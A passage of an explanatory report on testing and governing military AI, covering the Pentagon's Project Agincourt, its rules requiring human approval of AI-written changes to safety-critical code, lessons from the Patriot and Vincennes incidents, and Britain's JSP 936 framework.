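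Other plans would give the people who want the weapons a larger role in testing them. In September 2026 Hegseth began Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the project's leaders wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Senate's version of such a command would have its own authority to run operational tests.

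After studying the Patriot and the Vincennes, Ding recommended involving users early. Competitions are a good way to find a drone that flies badly, but a few hundred flights would almost never reveal a rare disaster. A command responsible for getting weapons into service quickly may also be reluctant to reject them.

The Pentagon's software rules have become stricter about code written by AI. Under an instruction in force since 8 September 2026, developers must treat such code as unverified, and a person must approve any change AI makes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* reports that the instruction also directs teams to plan testing early and connect operational evaluation with the delivery of new versions. These checks should catch coding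 mistakes but not errors in the specification.

Britain's rules for military AI are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. They apply to AI throughout the ministry, not just in weapons, from planning a system to retiring it. Project teams must assess a system's ethical risks as well as its safety, and each main part of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for AI. The ordinary safety rules, including ALARP, still apply. A British targeting assistant like Maven would therefore need an assessment even though it does not fire weapons, but JSP 936 does not set a general required error rate.
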